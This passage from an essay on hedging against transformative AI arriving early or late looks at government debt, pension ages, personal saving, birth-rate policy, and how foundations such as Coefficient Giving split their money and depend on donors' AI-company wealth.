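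The forecast also worsened between the two calculations. CBO's baseline for the mid-2050s rose by 19 points, partly because of tax cuts that Congress passed in July 2025. That increase is about half of what the extra productivity would save.

AI could create new pressures on the budget. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit by about five percentage points of GDP by 2036. However, people might live longer and collect more benefits, or lose their jobs and need support. Income might shift from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly, and an AI arms race might raise defence spending. Together with higher interest rates, these effects would offset between half and two-thirds of the improvement.

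Yale researchers found a similar problem with revenue. In their scenario of rapid AI growth and a falling share of income for workers, the government would collect an extra $216 billion in 2030, a tenth of the deficit CBO expects that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

If explosive growth doubled GDP in five years and interest stayed at 4%, the debt in the example would fall to about 69% of GDP, and Musk would be right. But a government that had borrowed less would also be fine then, so his forecast gives governments little reason to borrow more today.

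The better argument for borrowing is that if people in 2045 will be far richer than people in 2027, it seems unfair to ask the poorer generation to make sacrifices for the richer one. Dynan and her colleagues take this argument seriously but don't think it is decisive, because faster growth may also raise the return on saving. The argument also depends on the growth arriving. If it doesn't, the government will have left the debt to people who are no better able to repay it.

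### Pensions need long notice

Most public pension systems use today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners. The rate that workers have to pay is

*contribution rate = pension as a share of the average wage × pensioners per worker*

If the pension is 40% of the average wage and there are three workers for each pensioner, workers pay about 13% of their wages. With two workers for each pensioner, they pay 20%.

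Wages don't appear in the formula. If AI doubles them and pensions keep pace, workers still pay 20%. The rate falls to 10% only if pensions stay where they were, which would leave them at 20% of the average wage. If the gains go to profits instead of wages, contributions don't increase.

Faster growth makes public pensions more affordable in some countries than in others. In the United States, a pensioner's starting benefit reflects past wages but then rises only with prices, so faster growth gradually lowers the cost of pensions relative to GDP. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, so existing pensions rise at least as fast as wages and the Treasury saves much less.

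The US Social Security fund that pays retirement benefits will run out of reserves in 2032, according to Congressional Budget Office projections cited by the American Enterprise Institute. Growth that arrives in the second half of the 2030s would be too late to prevent that.

Governments can't make up for lost time by raising the retirement age quickly, because people plan decades ahead. When Congress raised the American age from 65 to 67 in 1983, it exempted everyone who would turn 65 before 2003, and the increase takes full effect only in 2027. Denmark decided in 2025 to raise its age to 70 in 2040. Britain passed a law in 1995 to raise women's pension age starting in 2010, and still faced years of protest from women who said they hadn't known. In 2024 the parliamentary ombudsman found that officials had been too slow to write to them.

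If a government waits until 2040 to see whether AI growth has covered its pension costs, and then gives fifteen years' notice of a higher pension age, it will save nothing before 2055. If it passes the law now and AI makes the increase unnecessary, it can cancel the increase at once and few people will complain. Dynan and her colleagues suggest lowering the pension age if AI leaves a permanent shortage of jobs. Legislating early is therefore a hedge with fairly small downsides, although some people will have saved more or planned a longer career than they needed to. A higher pension age is also unfair to people in physically hard jobs, who may be unable to work longer, so a government would need some exception for them.

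#### Saving for one's own retirement

Private saving is just as hard to correct late. A 45-year-old who saves $10,000 a year and earns 4% after inflation will have about $298,000 at 65. Suppose she instead follows Musk's advice, saves nothing for ten years, and then finds she needs the money. If she saves $10,000 a year from 55, she will have about $120,000 at 65. She would have to save nearly $25,000 a year to reach the original sum.

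If Musk is right, she will have given up $100,000 of spending over those ten years to build savings she doesn't need. That is a loss, but probably a smaller one than reaching 65 with less than half the money she was counting on.

Saving is also compatible with optimism about AI. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), the columnist Allison Schrager calls herself an AI optimist and says she has backed that view through the shares in her index fund. Like the donors in Maresca's argument for saving, she could gain if returns on capital rose as wages fell.

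Some people have stopped saving because they expect extinction. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money aside for retirement because he didn't expect the world to last. Expecting either abundance or extinction gives people a reason not to save, but they will lack savings if neither has arrived by the time they retire.

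There seems to be little survey evidence on how many people have changed their saving because of AI. The closest parallel may be fear of nuclear war. Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod reported in 1993 that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less. Their survey can't prove that fear caused them to save less, but it makes it plausible that forecasts about AI affect retirement saving too.

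### Fewer births and more machines

Some people argue that automation makes low birth rates harmless or even helpful. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said in 2024 that rich countries with shrinking populations could do well because they would adopt robots and AI quickly and have fewer workers to displace. Elon Musk disagrees, and has called falling birth rates a bigger danger to civilisation than global warming.

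Some evidence supports Fink's view. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2022 that industry automates faster in countries that are ageing faster, and that ageing explained about 35% of the differences between countries in their use of robots. Companies that are short of workers have more reason to automate. But these were mostly factory robots, so the finding doesn't show that machines can bathe a frail patient or run a village school.

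Machines also don't pay income tax or pension contributions. A government could tax their owners instead, but that would mean changing the tax system. Bove reports CBO's estimate that the administration's immigration actions will add half a trillion dollars to US deficits by 2035, even though CBO's forecast already includes some benefit from AI.

Fewer people may also mean fewer new ideas. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that if ideas come from people, a shrinking population can lead to stagnating living standards. AI that does research would remove this problem, but if it arrives late, the problem will remain until then.

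#### Twenty years to add a worker

If working age starts at 20, everyone working in 2050 will have been born by 2030. A government that decides in 2040 that it needs more births won't get its first extra workers until about 2061. In the meantime, it has to pay for more childcare and schooling while supporting a large retired population.

The delay also reduces the number of future parents. At 1.4 children per woman, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population stable, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. The grandchildren's generation is therefore 44% the size of their grandparents'. Raising the birth rate to 2.1 at that point would stop the decline but wouldn't replace the missing people.

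These lead times are a reason to act early only if governments know how to raise birth rates, since a country loses nothing by postponing a policy that wouldn't have worked. Their record so far is poor. South Korea spent more than $200 billion over about sixteen years trying to raise its birth rate, which still fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. Hungary's rate rose from about 1.25 in 2010 to 1.6 in 2021 while the government offered generous tax breaks and loans, but it has since dropped below 1.4.

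The best measures are probably those that parents value whatever happens to the birth rate, such as affordable childcare and housing. Immigration adds workers much faster than births do, since a nurse who arrives at 30 can start work within months. But many countries will be short of workers at the same time, and a government that has spent a decade telling voters that AI makes immigrants unnecessary may find it hard to change course.

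#### Whether to have children

Expectations about AI could also affect people's decisions about having children, but surveys haven't established whether they do. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed childless Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children. The most common reason, given by 57%, was that they didn't want to, while 38% mentioned the state of the world. AI might be part of that second answer, but Pew didn't list it separately.

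Money and work may affect how many children people have more than views about the distant future do. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries for its 2025 report. It found that 39% said financial limits had led, or would lead, them to have fewer children than they wanted, and 21% said the same of unemployment or insecure work. Widespread prosperity from AI could ease both worries, but AI could make jobs less secure first. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that American regions with more industrial robots had fewer marriages and fewer births within marriage, but more births outside it.

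A couple can usually postpone a first child for a few years and still have one. If they are 33 now and wait until 2041 to see whether AI has made family life affordable, they will be 48, and today's fertility treatment will probably not help them unless they froze eggs or embryos in time.

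## How large funders divide their money between early and late arrival

Like governments, some large foundations are counting on money from AI to cover later spending. They are spending faster in 2026 partly because they expect shareholders in AI companies to give away a great deal of money soon. Without those donations, the foundations will have less left to spend if transformative AI arrives late.

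Funders budget by cause, such as malaria, AI safety or farm animals, and none of those discussed here publishes a split by when transformative AI might arrive. Readers have to infer the split from what each programme would achieve under different arrival dates. The inference is rough because one grant can be useful under several of them.

Late arrival is underfunded if the next dollar aimed at it would do more good, after allowing for its probability, than the next dollar aimed at early arrival. Even exact figures for the current split wouldn't show whether this is true.

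### A billion dollars for global health

Coefficient Giving is the best funder to examine because it supports both AI safety and global health on a large scale and publicly explains its decisions. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

In October 2023 Coefficient Giving committed $300 million over three years to programmes that GiveWell recommends. In December 2025 it promised another $175 million for 2026, which GiveWell said would be a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving that year. Seven months later Coefficient raised the 2026 figure to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It calls this a one-off surge and doesn't promise to repeat it.

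It also halved its funding bar for global health, the minimum cost-effectiveness it will fund, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, this means paying up to $100 for an extra year of healthy life, compared with $50 before.

A lower bar lets slower programmes qualify. On Ord's curve, the programme described earlier, which pays out in years 10, 20 and 40, keeps about 41% of its naive value. If an analyst rated it at 3,000x before considering AI, the adjustment would lower that to about 1,230x, which is below the old bar but above the new one. Coefficient hasn't said that it adjusts individual grants this way.

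It is spending faster mainly because it expects other donors to give much more in the coming years. The best opportunities will then be harder to find, so a dollar can save more lives now. Giving more now also lets charities start growing, so they can use larger sums well later.

A secondary reason is that Coefficient and Good Ventures expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its head of global health, Otis Reid, have different AI timelines, and Coefficient describes the implications for health work as "more nuanced". A third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster.

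The extra money isn't mainly a bet on late arrival. Recent grants include $6.1 million to vaccinate children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $6.3 million to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that reduces child deaths. These programmes do little to build hospitals or railways for the 2040s. Most of their benefits come within a few years, and the lives saved don't depend on when AI arrives.

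Some of the money builds lasting capacity. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. It has lowered its bar for grants from eight to six times its benchmark, which may lead to about $90 million in additional grants this year.

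### Faster growth in AI spending

Coefficient Giving's AI budget is also growing quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

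This was faster than Berger expected. In March he warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because founding new organisations takes a lot of staff time. He also wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

Only part of Coefficient's AI budget is meant for early arrival. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across arrival dates. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. Coefficient doesn't mention a team like Zabel's for late arrival.

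Some of Coefficient's AI grants also take years to produce results. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, could be similarly useful in the 2030s.

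#### The gap between the two budgets

Coefficient Giving says in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. It expects to spend $10–30 million on a call for proposals to start filling this gap, equal to 1–3% of its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. Possible projects include tax systems that would still raise money if wages shrank, and better ways to track how AI affects call-centre jobs in poor countries.

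These projects prepare poor countries for the arrival of AI. Some would also be useful for decades without it, since a country with a better tax system can pay for more schools.

Coefficient is also creating new organisations that could spend the donations it expects. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) introduces Launchpad Funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* describes plans for at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three larger ones of $10 million or more, for a total of at least $32 million. Each fund should have the potential to spend over $100 million of other donors' money within several years.

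The last two columns of this table are inferences from what the programmes do.

| Coefficient's spending | Amount | If AI arrives before 2031 | If AI arrives after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion in 2026 | Most lives already saved | Same lives saved, little else left |
| AI safety, security and field growth | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Most valuable if it finishes in time | Skills and institutions last, some methods go out of date |
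| Biosecurity | Over $150 million by September 2026 | Valuable | Valuable |
| Call on health and transformative AI | $10–30 million | Valuable, but much may be unfinished | Better tax and health systems still help |
| Launchpad Funds | At least $32 million | Many funds only just running | Valuable if other donors keep them going |

The table leaves out much of Coefficient's slower work, such as scientific research, housing reform and a $120 million fund for economic growth and innovation. Even so, it shows that one of the two largest items is mostly fast aid that doesn't depend on the arrival date and the other is a mixture, so the two don't correspond to early and late arrival.

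#### Dividing money by worldview

Coefficient's practice of "worldview diversification" also hedges to some extent against late arrival. Karnofsky, then its head, described it in 2016 as giving substantial resources to each set of values and assumptions that seems plausible, instead of putting everything into the one that looks best. This keeps a budget for global health under a worldview focused on helping people alive today, even if the same money would go to AI under another worldview.

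A funder that diversifies by worldview may not be diversified by date, because if staff throughout the organisation come to expect AI soon, every worldview's budget may shift towards fast projects at once. AI timelines have already become one reason to spend the health budget sooner. Berger thinks the GiveWell money adds modest extra value through diversification, while Reid thinks the funding bar already accounts for the relevant benefits.

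### Funders that close, wait or start again

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over twenty years and close at the end of 2045. Its founders had meant it to outlive them by decades. He said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people now.

This schedule would work fairly well for a wide range of AI arrival dates, although it isn't based on an AI forecast. If AI is slow to arrive, the foundation can still pay for health programmes throughout the 2030s. But on Ord's curve, there is about a 41% chance that the foundation will close before transformative AI arrives, in which case somebody else would have to pay for whatever poor countries still needed after 2045.

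The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more money on paper. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and estimates, says the foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026, with perhaps $250 million of that for AI safety. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake's value. In effect, the foundation is saving for later, but its savings are in a single AI company.

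In August 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, moved away from a general reserve by replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team that usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The old fund's managers handed over roughly $1 million. The new fund focuses on AI but not necessarily on early arrival, since its remit includes training researchers.

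The Patient Philanthropy Fund is much closer to a deliberate hedge against transformative AI arriving late. The charity Founders Pledge set it up in 2021 with about $1 million, to invest for decades or even centuries unless an exceptional opportunity comes sooner. It could still have money in 2060, but it started with about a thousandth of what Coefficient is giving to GiveWell's recommendations this year.

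### When donors' wealth depends on AI

Coefficient expects its future donors to be rich largely because of AI. Olson (2026) wrote in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

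Estimates of the total vary with share prices. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned giving, according to KSL. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the figure at $40 billion a year and says it depends on the two listings.

Coefficient's current donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also have a connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* reports that the two moved their stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally.

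A crash could destroy much of this wealth. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78%. The table shows what the same fall would do to three of the largest sums.

| Money for charity | Value at listing or restructuring | After a 78% fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | $24.6 billion |
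| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Total | $317 billion | $69.7 billion |

Late arrival would make such a fall more likely, especially if the technology stopped improving. Public budgets might be tight for the same reason, and governments would seek help with schools and hospitals just as their richest donors became poorer. Coefficient would already have spent part of its own money, expecting others to take over.

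But transformative AI could arrive late without a permanent crash. Anthropic could earn large profits for decades from AI that falls short of transforming the world. Donors could also sell before prices fell. Many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of this giving is most exposed over the next few months. A donor who sells in 2027 and invests the proceeds more broadly would be much less exposed to a crash in 2032. Even $70 billion would be close to the Gates Foundation's recent endowment.

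Nobody can make the largest holders sell or donate quickly. The Anthropic fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so the rule that makes American foundations pay out a minimum share of their assets each year won't apply to it.

#### Betting on money that may not come

Coefficient acknowledges these risks, describing new funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some "extremely volatile assets", the share that donors will soon give to charity, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. If the assets are worth $1 trillion, donors give away 4% a year, and a tenth of that goes to global health and wellbeing, new funding is $4 billion a year. If each of the three numbers is half as large, new funding falls to $500 million a year.

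The three numbers may also move together. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that the sense of "extreme peril" and promise around AI should push people newly rich from AI to give urgently. If AI stalls, they might have less money and feel less urgency. But those who still gave might choose global health more often, because AI would seem less pressing.

How much a funder should spend early depends on how likely other donors are to add money later. Suppose a funder has $2 billion to spend over two five-year periods, and the good done in each period is the square root of the billions that all donors spend. Other donors may add $3 billion in the second period. If they do, spending the full $2 billion in the first period achieves about 5% more than spending $1 billion in each. If they don't, it achieves 29% less. Spending everything in the first period is therefore better than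 an even split only if the chance of the new money is above about 80%, while spending $1.5 billion first and keeping $500 million is better if the chance is above about 42%.

Coefficient's decision can be reasonable even though the donations may never arrive, provided it keeps a reserve. It thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero, and it would rather act now and adjust later. Adjusting would be hard for charities that had hired staff because of a one-off surge in funding.

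### Investing for the world where money matters most

A donor who practises mission hedging buys assets that should rise in value if the problem they work on gets worse. A climate charity might hold oil shares because they would probably do well if emissions were high, when the charity would need more money. Some people have suggested that AI safety donors should hold AI shares. If AI progressed unexpectedly fast, these donors would have more money when safety research was most urgent.

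In 2022, Michael Dickens, who researches investing for donors, compared a basket of AI shares with an ordinary portfolio that had the highest expected return for its level of risk and that the donor could enlarge by borrowing. The ordinary portfolio usually did better.

One problem was that share prices follow technical progress only loosely. Dickens found an average correlation of about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share returns. Shares in chip makers had correlations of 0.17 to 0.52 with three measures of AI progress, but the correlations for the American stock market as a whole were similar, at 0.15 to 0.50.

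Donors also have less to gain from hedging than companies do. A bakery with a 10% profit margin loses almost half its profit if the price of wheat rises by 5%, so insurance against that rise is very valuable. By contrast, if AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a dollar spent on safety research becomes only a little more useful.

Whether donors should hedge by buying AI shares depends on how unpredictable AI progress is. Dickens's estimates of its volatility ranged from 4% to 20% a year. At 20%, AI shares beat a global portfolio of stocks and bonds if their correlation with progress was at least 0.25. At 10%, they needed a correlation of 0.5, which he thought was about the most a donor could hope for. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't shift more money into mission hedging.

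Dickens's conclusion may be somewhat out of date, because in 2022 a donor could buy shares in few companies that worked only on AI. It also assumes that investors can borrow. He thought those who can't should probably do some mission hedging. Many foundations are reluctant to borrow in order to invest, so the case against AI shares is weaker for them than his main result suggests.

AI shares can leave a funder preparing for late arrival short of money when it needs it most, even if their average return is higher. Suppose $1 billion in AI shares would grow to $4 billion if AI arrives early and shrink to $400 million if it arrives late, while the same amount in a broad portfolio would grow to $1.5 billion in both cases. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the AI shares have the higher average value, $2.2 billion. But a fund for nursing schools needs the money mainly if AI arrives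 late, and in that case the AI shares would leave it with only about a quarter as much as the broad portfolio.

Such a fund can remove most of the danger by selling AI shares and buying ordinary ones, although a broad index also contains many technology companies. It doesn't need an investment that gains value when AI falls short of expectations. A foundation that supports both causes could keep some AI shares for its safety budget and invest the money for its long-horizon programmes more broadly.

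### Who is neglecting which date?

Ord suspects that people working on AI safety are betting on early arrival. If he is right, the field is neglecting late arrival. A commenter on his essay accepted the argument for broad timelines but thought the field hedged too little against early arrival.

The commenter argued that too many people are trying to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and too few are trying to delay AI. The less time there is, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment before it matters. Many others study different problems and assume they have decades. The commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

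The two disagree partly because they classify projects differently. Ord seems to look at when the people planning a project expect AI to arrive. The commenter asks whether the project would work if AI arrived then. Somebody might start a five-year research project in 2026 because they fear AI will arrive in 2029. That project would support Ord's suspicion that the field is preoccupied with early arrival, but it wouldn't reassure the commenter, because it would finish two years too late. Both could therefore be right that the field is planning badly.

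The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Giving to AI safety may therefore have more than tripled in a year, and short timelines are one reason for the increase. But the total doesn't show how funders divide their money between early and late arrival, because it includes training programmes and new institutions that could be more useful in 2040 than in 2028.

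Outside AI safety, critics usually complain that funders ignore early arrival. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, an essay by a grantmaker who works on alternatives to meat, puts at least a 50% chance on AGI or transformative AI within one to six years. It argues that effective altruist funders outside catastrophic-risk work aren't acting as if they believed this. Coefficient's description of its health, science and growth work supports that claim.

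Most of the world's money is also spent without regard to AI forecasts. The US National Institutes of Health, which doesn't base its budget on them, spends more than $45 billion a year, about 25 times the estimate for all AI safety philanthropy in 2026. Governments continue to build railways and train teachers on the assumption that people will need both. In that sense, late arrival has far more funding than early arrival.

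Ordinary spending can still be a poor hedge if it funds training for routine office work instead of clinics for drug trials. So the shortage is more likely to be in long-horizon programmes designed for decades of capable AI. Slow AI safety projects may also be short of money, if Ord's suspicion is correct, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### The figures that would settle it

Funders could answer much of this question by also estimating, for each grant, the year by which half the benefits will have arrived and how much of the grant's value would remain if transformative AI arrived in 2029, 2035 or 2050. Several people should make these estimates separately for the same sample of grants, to see whether they agree.

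Those scores would show where the money goes, but not where the next dollar would do the most good. To learn that, funders would have to compare the best proposals they turned down. Suppose Coefficient's best rejected slow project scored 900x after an adjustment for AI, and its best rejected fast one scored 500x. That would be direct evidence that it was spending too little on slow projects. If the scores were about equal, it would have no reason to move money, however unequal the totals were.

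Ord and his critic could test their claims on the same list of AI safety projects. Reviewers would ask whether each project could finish before 2029 and whether it would still be useful in 2045. The results would favor Ord if most projects could finish in time but would soon be obsolete, and his critic if few could finish in time.

Funders should also publish how much of their endowment and expected donations depends on AI companies. The first useful evidence may come in spring 2027, when most of Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. If they donate the money quickly, or move it into diversified investments set aside for charity, a later fall in AI shares will do less damage to the programmes needed if transformative AI arrives late.
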